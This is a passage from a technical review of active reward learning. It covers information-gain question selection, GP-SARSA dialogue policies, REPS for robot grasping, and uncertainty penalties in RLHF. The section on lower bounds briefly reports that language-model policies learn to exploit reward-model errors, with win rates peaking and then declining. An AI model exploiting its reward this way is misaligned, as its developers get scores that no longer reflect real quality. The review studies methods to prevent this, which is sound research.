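|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference, $v$ | 0.02 | 2 |
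| Predicted probability of A | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy of the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy if the rewards were known | 0.991 bits | 0.59 bits |
| Information gain | 0.009 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Probability of A next time, if the person picks A | 50.6% | 73% |

When two options are nearly identical, the robot knows little about either one's reward, but it knows that the two rewards are almost the same. The person's choice between them is close to a coin toss, so the robot learns almost nothing from it. The rewards of two dissimilar options may differ a lot, and the person's choice shows which is higher. A rule that chose the question with the least predictable answer would rank the two pairs equally.

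In the extreme case, the robot asks the person to compare an episode with itself. Then $v$ and the information gain are both 0. Bıyık and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which chose questions to rule out as many reward functions as possible, could ask this useless question.

In both versions of their paper, the shortcut for the second term appears to contain an error. It uses a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, but the response model has $2\sigma^2$, so the shortcut treats people as more certain than the model assumes. With the noise in the example, the printed formula gives 0.23 bits for a pair whose rewards the robot already knows to differ by exactly 1, when the correct value is 0. If the experiments used this formula, the robot may have wasted some of its questions.

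Information gain can also help quantify the dispute about ratings. Suppose two episodes have independent rewards with a variance of 1, and a person judges each with a noise variance of 0.1. A rating of one episode then provides $\tfrac12\log_2(1+1/0.1)$, or 1.73 bits, and a comparison of the two provides about 0.69 bits. For both to be equally informative, the noise variance of a rating would have to be about six times that of each judgement in a comparison. None of the studies above measured this ratio for robot behaviour. A comparison also requires the robot to show two episodes instead of one.

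### Simulated robots and a game of mini-golf

Bıyık and colleagues first tested their method with simulated people, which were programs that answered according to a known reward function plus noise. One task was driving while another car cut in, described by four features such as speed and distance to the other car. The other task, described by two features, was a robot hitting a falling capsule towards some baskets. Each method asked up to 200 questions, and the researchers repeated each test five times.

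When the true reward was a quadratic function of the features, the GP predicted new answers better than a linear reward model that also chose its questions actively. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster but the GP caught up. Choosing questions by information gain clearly worked better than choosing them at random. Most random episodes are uninteresting, so the test pairs came from a deliberately varied set. Bıyık and colleagues warn that random questions could look just as good as those chosen by information gain if the test set were full of uninteresting episodes.

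The journal version adds a simulated swimmer with ten features. On this task, the GP still did worse than the linear model after 200 questions, which the researchers attribute to the number of features.

Ten people tested three methods with a robot playing a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot did not know the scores or where the targets were, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 50 comparison questions in shuffled order: 15 for each method, and five about random pairs to test the methods' predictions. The robot then played the best shot according to each method, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

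| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| GP, questions chosen by information gain | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Linear model, questions chosen by information gain | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| GP, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |

The active GP's lead over both alternatives was statistically significant on both measures. The accuracy figures come from only 50 test answers. The active GP predicted about 37 of them correctly, and each alternative predicted about 31. The ratings are stronger evidence because they measure what the robot learned to do.

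A linear model also could not handle the task, because it can give higher scores to harder or softer shots, and to shots farther left or right, but it can't give the highest score to a moderate shot at a target in the middle. The fairer test of choosing questions is to compare the GP with chosen questions to the GP with random ones. In that comparison, choosing the questions improved the final shot by 1.8 points on the nine-point scale.

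The study does not show that people find comparisons easier than scores. The same ten people scored every target before the game and rated single shots after it.

Choosing questions by information gain means learning about every kind of episode, including many that are probably bad. When the robot only has to find the best episode, the journal version offers a variant in which one of the two episodes is always the one currently estimated to be best. In the driving task, the variant found good behaviour sooner, but the original method did better in the end, probably because the variant sometimes ignored a region that contained the best episode. With the swimmer, the variant stayed ahead for all 200 questions. The variant also chose questions faster. With 1,000 stored episodes, which make about 500,000 possible pairs, the original method took about 80 seconds to choose a pair and the variant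 took 0.12 seconds.

*Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) also focuses on finding the best option. It derives an exact formula for a score that looks one answer ahead, a calculation that researchers had considered intractable for comparisons. The resulting method often beat existing ones on standard test problems.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty about the reward function as useful. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) argues that a robot needs to know the reward only well enough to behave correctly. If two reward functions rank every episode in the same order, it may not matter which is true.

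Their method lets the designer define a similarity $s(R,R')$ between two reward functions. It then chooses the question after which the reward functions that remain plausible should be most alike. The score of a question is

$$\sum_q \frac{\mathbb{E}_{R,R'}\left[P(q\mid R)\,P(q\mid R')\,s(R,R')\right]}{P(q)}$$

where the sum covers the possible answers, and $R$ and $R'$ are independent draws from what the robot currently believes. The robot can use the same draws to score every possible question, so it doesn't have to update its beliefs for each one.

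Suppose four reward functions are equally likely. Two of them make a robot serve tea and two make it serve coffee. Within each pair, the functions differ only in how they value something the robot will never do. One question would separate tea from coffee, and another would separate the two functions within each pair. If people answer without error, both questions have the same information gain, 1 bit. But if the similarity is 1 for functions that lead to the same drink and 0 otherwise, the first question scores 1 and the second scores 0.5, the same as asking nothing.

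Information gain is a special case of this method, with a particular choice of $s$. Information Directed Reward Learning has a similar aim, but it must find the best policy for several candidate rewards. Ellis and colleagues need only a measure of similarity between reward functions, such as how well one predicts the choices the other implies.

The researchers tested the method on rewards learned in one setting and used in another, with simulated answers throughout. In one test, a robot arm learned where a patient wanted a spoon, and they then evaluated the reward on a different model of arm. In another, the system learned a standard of writing quality from a Reddit forum about pets' health and applied it to a philosophy forum. The new method beat information gain in every test, by up to 85%.

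Part of this advantage arose because the designer gave the new method examples from the setting where the reward would be used, and information gain had no way to use them. The comparison therefore shows the value of choosing questions for a setting known in advance. If the designer guessed that setting wrongly, the method could ask questions that miss what the robot needs to learn.

### How many comparisons are enough?

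In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) set the stricter goal of correctly predicting the preferred option for every pair in a collection. Their main application is pairs of chatbot responses. They assume the difference in reward between two responses, the *gap*, is a weighted sum of known features, so their model is linear and not a GP.

Earlier methods of this kind ask about the pairs with the most uncertain gaps. Zhao and Jun object that a wide range of plausible values is harmless if the whole range lies above zero, because the preferred response is already clear. A narrower range that includes zero needs more answers. They therefore measure the difficulty of a collection by

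$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\,\max_{\text{pairs}}\,\frac{\text{variance of the estimated gap}}{\text{gap}^2}$$

where λ is here the share of questions that goes to each pair, and the variance is the value per question asked. The main term in their limit on the number of questions is proportional to $\rho^*$, apart from logarithmic factors. The limit is low for a collection of clear preferences and high for one with many close calls. They also prove that no reliable method can do much better on this term, provided that no answer is close to certain in advance.

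The gaps are unknown at the start, so the method works in rounds. In each round, people answer a batch of questions, and the method uses their answers to estimate the gaps, drop the pairs it has settled, and plan the next batch. Its guarantee holds only for questions chosen without using the answers, so people must answer all the questions again at the end, which adds to the effort the method is meant to reduce.

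Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler rule, which is to ask about the pair with the largest uncertainty minus estimated gap. They compare it with the usual approach on $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. The usual approach needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ questions, because it repeats questions about every pair until the hardest is settled. The new rule needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 questions for the usual approach and 200 for the new rule, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

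About half of those 200 questions concern the one close pair. In Zhao and Jun's model, a person shown that pair picks the better response only 52.5% of the time, and choosing the wrong one does little harm because the two are almost equally good. They ask about it anyway because they want a reward model to rank all the responses, not just identify the best one. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) instead treats ambiguous comparisons as unreliable and looks for informative questions that people can answer with confidence. For a robot that only has to find a good shot, asking a hundred questions about a close pair is rarely worthwhile.

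## Using the learned reward to update the policy

The restaurant service's policy learns from the return, or total reward, of each call. Su and colleagues award 20 points for success and subtract one point per turn, so a seven-turn call earns 13 if it succeeds and −7 if it fails. To determine success, the service uses the caller's verdict if it asked for one and the predicted label otherwise.

### Hard verdicts and expected returns

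The reward model computes a probability of success $p$, but Su and colleagues reduce it to a binary label and give the policy a final reward of either 20 or 0. They could instead have used the expected return, which is $20p-7$ for a seven-turn call. At $p = 0.9$, the expected return is 11, while the binary label gives a return of 13.

The hard verdict is never more than 3 points from the expected return, because the service stops using its own verdict when $p$ is between 15% and 85%. But a difference that small can still change which action looks better. Suppose skipping a confirmation question shortens calls from seven turns to six and lowers the success rate from 99% to 90%. With hard verdicts, the short calls have a return of 14 and the long ones 13, so the policy learns to skip the question. The expected returns are 12 for the short calls and 12.8 for the long ones, so the policy should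 keep asking.

The hard verdict has an advantage over the expected return if the probabilities are poorly calibrated, because it only requires $p$ to be on the correct side of one half, not to be accurate.

Su and colleagues also trained a neural network on simulated calls to predict the return directly. They trained it to minimise squared error, so its output estimates the expected return, which already includes the penalty for each turn. With only 1,000 training calls, a network that predicted success or failure was more accurate, and they used that type for live training.

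The two systems also treat people's answers differently. The robot's learning algorithm always receives the reward model's predicted mean, even for a grasp the expert has just rated, so the model smooths out some of the noise in the rating. The dialogue policy instead receives the caller's answer unchanged. If a satisfied caller presses the wrong button, the noise model limits the effect on later predictions, but the policy still receives a reward of −7 for that call instead of 13.

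### GP-SARSA

One return for a whole call does not show which turns were good, so the service's learning algorithm, GP-SARSA, estimates the value of each action in each *belief state*. A belief state is the set of probabilities the service assigns to what the caller wants and what has happened so far. The value $Q(b,a)$ is the expected total reward from now until the end of the call if the service takes action $a$ in belief state $b$.

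GP-SARSA models $Q$ with a Gaussian process, so the dialogue system contains two GPs that do different jobs.

| | Reward model | GP-SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 64 numbers for a whole call | A belief state and an action, at every turn |
| Output | Probability that the caller would say yes | Points expected by the end of the call |
| Learns from | Calls that callers rated | All calls that have a reward |
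| Use of its uncertainty | Deciding whether to ask the caller | Deciding which action to try |

The algorithm treats each reward as the drop in value from one turn to the next, plus noise:

$$r_t = Q(b_t,a_t)-Q(b_{t+1},a_{t+1})+\text{noise}$$

After the last turn there is no next value, so the second term disappears. In a successful seven-turn call, the reward is −1 after each of the first six turns and 19 after the seventh. The remaining total is 13 at the first turn, 14 at the second and 19 at the last. In a failed call, these totals are −7, −6 and −1. A wrong verdict changes each of the seven totals by 20 points.

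For completed calls, the update formula in the 2013 paper by Gašić and colleagues simplifies to ordinary GP regression on these totals, though they do not write it this way:

$$\bar Q(b,a)=k^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}g$$

This is the formula for the mean in the robot's reward model, except that the observed totals $g$ replace the ratings and belief–action pairs replace the episodes. The estimated value of an action is a weighted sum of the totals observed after the service took the same action in similar situations.

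An occasional wrong verdict matters less as calls accumulate. Suppose the prior variance is 16, the noise variance is 25, and five calls pass through the same belief state and action, each with a total reward of 13 still to come. The estimated value is 9.9. If the service wrongly records one of the five as a failure, the estimate falls to 6.9. After 50 such calls, one wrong verdict lowers it only from 12.6 to 12.2. But if the reward model makes the same mistake about every call of some type, more calls reduce GP-SARSA's uncertainty without correcting the value.

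The kernel for this GP is the product of a kernel for actions and a kernel for belief states. The action kernel is 1 if two actions are the same and 0 otherwise, so experience of asking for an area does not directly affect the estimated value of offering a restaurant. The service chooses from 20 general actions, and hand-written rules fill in the details.

The belief kernel multiplies matching probabilities and adds the products. Su and colleagues first sort the probabilities for what the caller wants from highest to lowest, so an 80% probability that the caller wants somewhere cheap is treated the same as an 80% probability that they want somewhere expensive. They can be treated alike because the next action should be the same in both cases. The service can then, from the first call, apply what it learns about one price range to the others.

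The 2013 version chooses an action by drawing a random value from each action's bell curve and taking the action with the highest draw. It therefore sometimes tries actions whose values are uncertain, but rarely tries clearly bad ones. In simulated training, this gave callers much better service than the common alternative of taking a completely random action at a fixed rate.

However, the variances depend only on how often the service has visited similar points, and they shrank so quickly that the policy settled too early on a mediocre strategy. Gašić and colleagues therefore tripled the standard deviations during live training and restored them for the final test.

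Storing every turn would soon make the calculation slow. Five hundred calls of seven turns give 3,500 belief–action pairs, and factorising a table of that size takes about 7 billion operations. GP-SARSA therefore keeps a *dictionary*, a much smaller set of representative pairs. It adds a new pair only if the stored pairs cannot closely reproduce the new pair's kernel values. Otherwise, it uses the new reward to adjust the estimates at the stored pairs.

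GP-SARSA receives no information about how reliable each reward is, so it assumes the same noise whether 13 points come from a caller's yes or a prediction of 86%. A designer could assign more noise to predicted labels. At a $p$ of 0.9, for example, the 20-point bonus has a variance of 400 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 36, more than the noise variance of 25 in the example above.

### Relative entropy policy search

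The grasping robot has a simpler problem because it decides only once per episode how to set the 15 joints of its hand. Its policy is a bell-shaped distribution over those settings. Daniel and colleagues improved this policy with relative entropy policy search (REPS), which repeats four steps.

1. The robot draws 15 combinations of joint settings from the current policy and tries them.
2. The reward model predicts a rating $R_i$ for each grasp from its fingertip forces.
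3. REPS gives each grasp a weight proportional to $\exp\left((R_i-V)/\eta\right)$.
4. It fits a new distribution to the 15 grasps, counting each according to its weight.

The baseline $V$ is the reward expected from the robot's starting situation, so a grasp isn't weighted more heavily just because it had an easy start. The baseline cancels out if every grasp starts the same way. The *temperature* η controls how strongly the weights favour the best grasps.

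For example, three grasps bend one joint by 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and the reward model predicts ratings of 0, 10 and 20 for them. At a temperature of 10, their weights are in the ratio 1 to 2.7 to 7.4, or 9%, 24% and 67% of the total. These weights move the centre of the policy from 20 to 25.8 degrees.

At the same temperature, overrating the first grasp by 10 points multiplies its weight by $e$, or about 2.7, and moves the new centre to 23.6 degrees. An overestimate of 30 points would multiply the weight by about 20. The exponential makes REPS sensitive to large overestimates, while a large underestimate only removes one grasp from consideration.

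The designer doesn't set the temperature directly. REPS calculates it from a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far the policy may move in one update:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new policy}\,\|\,\text{old policy})\le\varepsilon$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. In the example, a temperature of 10 corresponds to a limit of about 0.27. A stricter limit of 0.1 would raise the temperature to about 17.5, and the same 10-point error would then multiply a weight by only 1.8. Smaller steps slow learning but reduce the harm from a wrong reward.

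Small policy updates keep old ratings relevant. Daniel and colleagues chose REPS partly because it is designed to "stay close to the data", and the reward model is reliable only near grasps that the expert has rated. With an amplitude of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, one rating removes about 71% of the variance for a grasp half a length scale away, 33% at one length scale, and almost none at three. If the policy jumped that far, the robot would have to start collecting ratings again.

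The protection is imperfect because REPS limits the change in joint settings, while the reward model measures distance in fingertip forces. A slight change in one joint can make a finger miss the object, which changes the forces completely. Fifteen grasps are also very few for fitting a distribution over 15 joints, so the fitted policy may move farther than the limit on the weights suggests.

Daniel and colleagues give two different orders for the updates. In their pseudocode, REPS updates the policy before the robot asks the expert about the new batch, but in their text, the expert's ratings come first. The order in the text makes more sense because a reward model with no ratings predicts 0 for every grasp. If REPS updated the policy first, it would weight every grasp in the first batch equally, and the robot would learn nothing from that batch.

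### What to pass on when the reward is uncertain

The reward model produces a mean and a standard deviation for each grasp, but REPS needs a single number per grasp. The table shows four ways to get one, using predicted ratings of 50 ± 5 for a familiar grasp and 60 ± 30 for an unfamiliar one. The last column gives the unfamiliar grasp's weight divided by the familiar one's, at a temperature of 10.

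| Reward passed to the learner | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, μ | 50 | 60 | 2.7 |
| Random draw from the prediction | usually 45 to 55 | usually 30 to 90 | varies |
| Lower bound, μ − σ | 45 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Upper bound, μ + σ | 55 | 90 | 33 |

Daniel and colleagues update the policy using the Gaussian process's mean reward estimate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) explains the usual objection to this with two actions whose estimated rewards are almost equal. If the more uncertain action has the slightly higher estimate, a learner that only maximises the estimate will choose it, although the safer action is more reasonable. An optimiser that searches through many episodes also tends to find those whose rewards the model overestimates.

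The objection is weaker for a GP than for a model that produces an unadjusted estimate, because a GP already pulls its predictions for unfamiliar episodes towards the prior mean, which is 0 for the robot. If the model's assumptions are correct, the predicted mean is the best single guess, and choosing the grasp with the highest predicted mean gives the highest expected rating.

The zero prior also helps by drawing the policy toward unfamiliar grasps early in training and away from them later, without any explicit bonus or penalty. A completely unfamiliar grasp has a predicted reward of 0, which is better than the −800 ratings the robot's known grasps get while they are failing, but worse than the +800 of the successful grasps it has later.

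Drawing rewards at random from the GP encourages the policy to try uncertain options. But if the system draws a separate reward for each episode, two nearly identical grasps can get very different rewards, which only adds noise. The system can instead draw one complete reward function and use it for a whole batch. Similar grasps then get similar rewards, and the whole batch trains the policy on one plausible version of what the expert likes.

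Separate draws also favour uncertain grasps when the learner uses exponential weights. A lucky draw raises a weight by more than an equally unlucky draw lowers it. A formula from Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, gives the size of the effect. If the reward follows a bell curve, averaging the exponential weight over it is equivalent to using a reward of

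$$\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where β plays the role of the temperature. At a β of 10, this is 105 for the unfamiliar grasp and 51 for the familiar one. Random draws thus have an optimistic effect on average, even though the draws themselves are centred on the mean.

The pessimistic counterpart is $\mu-\sigma^2/2\beta$. Hahami and colleagues derive it by imagining an adversary who chooses the true reward distribution but is penalized for moving it away from the model's prediction. The formula gives 15 for the unfamiliar grasp and 49 for the familiar one. As β grows, the adversary shifts the distribution less and the reward approaches the mean.

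The size of the formula's penalty for uncertainty depends on a simplifying choice. Hahami and colleagues use the same β to penalize the adversary and to limit the policy's movement, though they say the two values need not be equal. The paper is purely theoretical, so it gives no evidence that the resulting penalty works well.

Pessimism is a particular problem in active reward learning because the robot can ask only about grasps it has tried. If a penalty steers the policy away from unfamiliar grasps, the expert never rates them and the uncertainty remains. An upper bound instead gives unfamiliar grasps a bonus, which disappears once the expert has rated a few of them.

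An uncertainty bonus shrinks only if people give feedback. In the dialogue system, callers who hang up leave the variance high, so the bonus could reward the policy indefinitely for the kinds of call that people abandon. It would be safer to use optimism only when choosing questions, for example with an upper confidence bound, and to update the policy with the mean or a lower bound.

### Evidence on lower bounds

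The recent experiments use language models. Developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Usually nobody rates new responses during this training, so the reward model's mistakes remain uncorrected, and the language model eventually learns to exploit them.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a small language model with several kinds of reward. Another AI model judged how often the small model's responses beat those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The win rate was 14.6% before training. In each run it rose, then fell as the policy began to exploit the reward. The table gives the peak win rates.

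| Reward | Highest win rate | Training step at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| One standard reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Lowest of five models | 50.3% | 896 |
| Mean of five minus half their variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| Sun and colleagues' penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The two lower bounds based on five models delayed the decline, but so did the plain mean of the five. The delay therefore seems to come from using several models. The pessimism of the lower bounds added only 0.8 to 3.3 points to the peak.

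Sun and colleagues got their best result with a different measure of uncertainty. Their reward model predicts a normal distribution for each response's reward, and their penalty depends on how much that distribution overlaps with those of other responses. The policy did worse when they instead subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation, which is the method closest to using a GP's lower bound. It also did worse when they used a random draw from each response's distribution as the reward.

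The overlap measure depends on a response's predicted score as well as on how unsure the model is about it. A response whose predicted score is far above all the others overlaps with few of them, so it gets a small penalty even if its own curve is fairly wide. Ordinary responses with middling scores get larger penalties. The result therefore supports this penalty more than it supports lower bounds in general. When the penalty was five times as strong, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

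A system can also respond to uncertainty by changing its behaviour less. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) begins with ten reward models that were trained in the same way on the same data but gave clearly different scores to one answer about who created Superman. Standard training already penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. The paper's method multiplies this penalty by the variance of the reward, so a response with an uncertain reward keeps roughly the probability it had before training, whether its predicted score is high or low.

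For each of seven combinations of language model and reward source, the experiment compared 80 policies trained with the new method to 80 trained with the standard one. The average true reward was statistically the same for both methods. The new method reduced the risk of ending up worse than the starting policy in all seven cases, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 29% to 24% in the two weakest.

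These results suggest that accounting for variance makes training more dependable without making the typical policy better, but the "true" reward came from other AI models rather than people. Part of the lower risk may also come from taking smaller steps, because the new method penalised movement more heavily than the standard one when the variance exceeded 1. In six of the seven cases, this happened whenever the range of plausible scores for a response was wider than about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale.

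Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also reduce the influence of uncertain rewards. They work with a training method that compares each response's reward with the average of its group. In their example, a good, concise answer gets a reward of 8 and a wordy one gets a mistaken 20. The average is 9, so training discourages the good answer. Their remedy multiplies each response's deviation from the average by

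$$\frac{\text{variance of real differences in quality}}{\text{variance of real differences in quality}+\text{noise variance for this response}}$$

The response has half its usual influence if the two variances are equal, and a tenth if the noise variance is nine times the other.

This would stop the policy from copying the wordy answer. But the method still uses the plain average of the group, including the mistaken 20, so the good answer remains below average and training discourages it. Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces exploitation of the reward and improves the trained policy. But they report experiments only on how well the model predicts rewards, and leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

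A lower bound is less needed for the robot and the restaurant service than in these experiments, because both systems can ask a person about an uncertain episode. REPS also keeps each policy update small. A lower bound would help most where asking doesn't work, such as for types of call that callers rarely rate.

### Rewards that go out of date

The reward model keeps changing while the policy learns from it. Suppose the service's 60th call lasts seven turns, and the reward model, trained on 50 ratings, estimates a 12% chance that it succeeded. The service records a reward of −7 without asking the caller. By the 400th call, the model has many more ratings and would estimate 90% for the same call. The correct reward now appears to be 13, but GP-SARSA has already used the −7 to estimate the value of all seven actions.

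How much this matters depends on how long the learning algorithm keeps old rewards. The robot's version of REPS calculates each update from the latest 15 grasps, using the current reward model. Old rewards affect the update only through the current policy, which they helped shape, and later batches can correct their effect. GP-SARSA learns from every call since the start, and Su and colleagues don't describe a step for revising earlier predicted labels.

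Researchers who train simulated robots with neural networks had the same problem. Algorithms that learn only from new experience cope well with a changing reward but need a lot of experience. *Off-policy* algorithms need less because they store past actions and learn from them repeatedly, but this means they also reuse outdated rewards.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) solved this in *PEBBLE* by *relabelling*, which means recalculating the reward of every stored action each time the system updates its reward model. They report that reusing all past experience in this way greatly reduced the experience and human feedback needed. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, says that learning from the old labels may be unstable and that relabelling stabilises it. *PRIMT* (2025), which takes its feedback from large pretrained models, also relabels all stored rewards in its experiments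 whenever the system learns a new reward model.

The restaurant service could do the same if it kept each call's 64-number representation and its sequence of belief states and actions. Predicting new labels for a few hundred calls takes almost no time. Removing the old rewards from GP-SARSA is harder, because the dictionary method has already merged them into its estimates. The service would have to rebuild those estimates from the beginning by replaying the stored calls with their new rewards. It should leave callers' own answers unchanged, since they don't depend on the reward model.

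The choice between hard verdicts and expected returns affects how often calls need relabelling. A hard verdict changes only if the predicted probability $p$ crosses 0.5, but the return then changes by 20 points. An expected return goes slightly out of date with every new rating. If $p$ rises from 0.86 to 0.95 for a seven-turn call, the return based on the hard verdict stays at 13, while the expected return rises from 10.2 to 12.

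Relabelling can spread a new fault in the reward model to every predicted label in the history at once, because all of these labels then come from the latest version. The old labels come from many versions, so their mistakes partly differ. A run of misleading answers or a bad refit of the kernel settings could cause such a fault. A cautious service would relabel only after checking the new model against recent callers' answers that were not used to fit it. The natural time to do so is after the refit every 20 calls, when predictions can change most.

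## How many questions were saved in the dialogue and robot trials

Both systems learned from far fewer ratings than episodes. The restaurant service trained a policy over 850 calls using answers from about 150 callers, and the robot hand learned to lift a box upright from six ratings in its quickest trial. It is harder to tell how much of this saving came from choosing the questions well, because neither live trial included a version that asked the same number of questions at random.

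### The dialogue trial

Su and colleagues trained the service on paid callers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They compared four sources of reward and kept the rest of the service the same:

- *Every caller*: the service used every caller's answer as it stood.
- *Agreement*: the service learned only from calls where the caller's answer matched the objective check.
- *Simulator*: a neural network trained on 1,000 simulated calls decided whether each call had succeeded, and callers' answers played no part.
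- *Active GP*: the service used the confidence threshold to choose between the caller's answer and the GP's verdict.

For each source, they trained three policies on 500 calls each, then continued training the every-caller and active GP systems to 850 calls. The table gives the percentage of calls that callers rated successful, with standard errors.

| Source of reward | Answers used per policy | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
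|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | about 700, to get 500 usable calls | 85.0 ± 2.1 | not run |
| Simulator | 0 | 89.0 ± 1.8 | not run |
| Every caller | 850 | 90.7 ± 1.7 | 87.1 ± 1.0 |
| Active GP | about 150 | 91.7 ± 1.6 | 90.9 ± 0.9 |

The three active GP policies handled 2,550 calls in total and used 454 answers, or 18%. That is about 151 answers per policy, of which at most 50 can have come from its first 50 calls, when the threshold was still falling. On average, then, each policy used an answer in at least one in eight of its remaining 800 calls.

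Between calls 400 and 500, the active GP was one percentage point ahead of the system that used every answer, a difference that chance could easily explain. The standard errors give a 95% interval from 3.5 points worse to 5.5 points better for the active GP, which rules out a large loss from using fewer answers, though a small loss is still possible.

Between calls 500 and 850, the active GP led by 3.8 points, which Su and colleagues report as statistically significant. Their standard errors match the values obtained by pooling all three policies' 1,050 calls and treating them as independent. But calls handled by the same policy are not independent, since a policy that settled on a poor strategy does badly in all of them. If the true success rates of policies trained in the same way vary with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, the lead is no longer significant. With only three policies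 per system, variation of that size would be hard to detect or rule out.

The gap opened mainly because the every-caller system dropped from 90.7% to 87.1%, while the GP system barely changed. Su and colleagues suggest that wrong answers from callers held the every-caller system back. That may be right, but it doesn't obviously explain a late decline, because occasional wrong rewards should affect GP-SARSA less as calls accumulate. The decline is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be chance.

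All of these percentages come from callers' ratings, and callers in the 2011 trial rated as successful more than half of the calls that had not completed their assignment. Su and colleagues also computed the objective check, but they compare the systems only on callers' ratings. This may be unfair to the agreement system, which learned from calls that satisfied both measures. The ratings also come from training calls, when the policies were still changing, rather than from a separate test of the finished policies.

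### What the saving consisted of

In their 2018 account of the trial, Su and colleagues say that they asked callers after each call whether it had been successful, so the GP system did not reduce the number of questions callers were asked. The 454 "queries" are therefore the answers that the system used for learning. The researchers used the other 2,096 callers' answers only to measure success.

This was sensible because it gave a rating for every call, but it means the trial counted labels and did not measure annoyance. It can't show whether people are happier with a service that rarely asks for feedback, or whether they are more likely to answer when it does. Paid callers also had a reason to stay on the line that ordinary callers don't have.

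The method didn't save calls either. The active GP policies trained on as many calls as the others, and all four systems had passed an 80% success rate after about 500 calls. Only the agreement system needed extra calls, because it discarded some.

If only the number of questions mattered, the simulator would be the better choice. The network trained on simulated calls needed no answers from live callers, and its 89.0% was not significantly different from the GP's 91.7%, though Su and colleagues note that the network's learning curve fell behind the GP's after the first 300 calls. The case for the GP is that a simulator is costly to build and simulated callers resemble real ones poorly.

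### Choosing questions or smoothing answers

The active GP system differed from the every-caller system in two ways, either of which could have produced its lead. It used answers from selected calls only, and for the other calls it replaced the caller's answer with a prediction based on the answers of many similar callers.

Su and colleagues think the prediction is the more likely explanation, because the GP averages out some of the callers' mistakes. This supports fitting a noise-tolerant reward model, and would do so even if the service chose its questions at random. A GP trained on answers from every caller, with its predictions used as rewards, might have done even better, since it would have had more than five times as many answers to average.

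Su's thesis includes a test that is not in the papers. He compared the active GP, at a threshold of 0.85, with a GP that asked for feedback after every other call, using simulated callers who gave the wrong answer 35% of the time. The active GP reached about 93% success, while the other levelled off at a worse policy. Su concludes that the uncertainty estimate helped the system find the useful questions.

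The numbers don't quite fit that conclusion. With this much noise, a caller says yes after 65% of successful calls and 35% of failed ones. A GP that had learned these rates correctly would never predict a yes with more than 65% probability. Its prediction for every call would then fall between 15% and 85%, so the active version would ask every caller. Either the active version asked about more calls than the alternating one, or it stopped asking when it should not have because its GP was overconfident.

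Su doesn't report how many questions the active version asked in this test, so it is unclear which happened. If it stopped asking early, it may have done better only because it asked fewer questions. Both versions used callers' answers unchanged as rewards, so the alternating version received a wrong reward in at least 17.5% of its calls, however good its GP became. A version that asked rarely and predicted well would avoid most of those errors, even if it chose its questions at random.

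### The simulated arm

Daniel and colleagues tested their method mainly on a simulated arm with five joints, which had to reach a target. The reward was 1,000 minus 100 points for each unit of distance from the target. A program stood in for the expert and added random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. To make the problem harder, the researchers gave the GP reward model the joint angles rather than the position of the arm's tip, so it had to learn the arm's geometry from the ratings. They ran most settings ten times. Learning looked much the same when a person gave the ratings instead, using a sliding scale.

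The four acquisition functions led to similar final rewards but required very different numbers of questions. The upper confidence bound required far more than the others, as expected, since it favors unfamiliar episodes. Probability of improvement required the fewest and led to a slightly lower final reward than the others. The researchers chose it for the real robot hand because it required so few questions.

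The rule that ends questioning when the top-scoring episode already has a rating required considerably fewer questions than moving on to the runner-up, and gave an equally good final policy. In 2015, Daniel and colleagues removed this rule and let the arm ask about any past episode instead of only the latest batch. Probability of improvement then needed almost twice as many questions. The true effect is probably larger, because they had also raised the noise-ratio threshold κ from 1.1 to 1.5, which should have reduced the number of questions.

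Expected policy divergence, which scores how much an answer would change the policy, needed neither restriction. When both methods were tuned to reach similar rewards on the robot arm, it required fewer questions than probability of improvement, and the questions stopped at around episode 400, when the policy had settled. Under probability of improvement the questions continued, because its formula doesn't account for whether the policy is still learning. The version of expected policy divergence that assumes a rating one standard deviation above the prediction led to more questions than versions that assume a lower rating or try both.

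The difference was larger on a simulated pendulum, whose motor was too weak to lift it directly and had to swing it back first. Expected policy divergence needed less than half as many questions and performed slightly better. The reward was easy to model in this test because the model's only input was the same quantity that the simulated expert used to calculate the rating. Daniel and colleagues also ran expected policy divergence on a real pendulum, but did not test another acquisition function there for comparison. The robot learned the swing in all three trials, with an average of about eight ratings.

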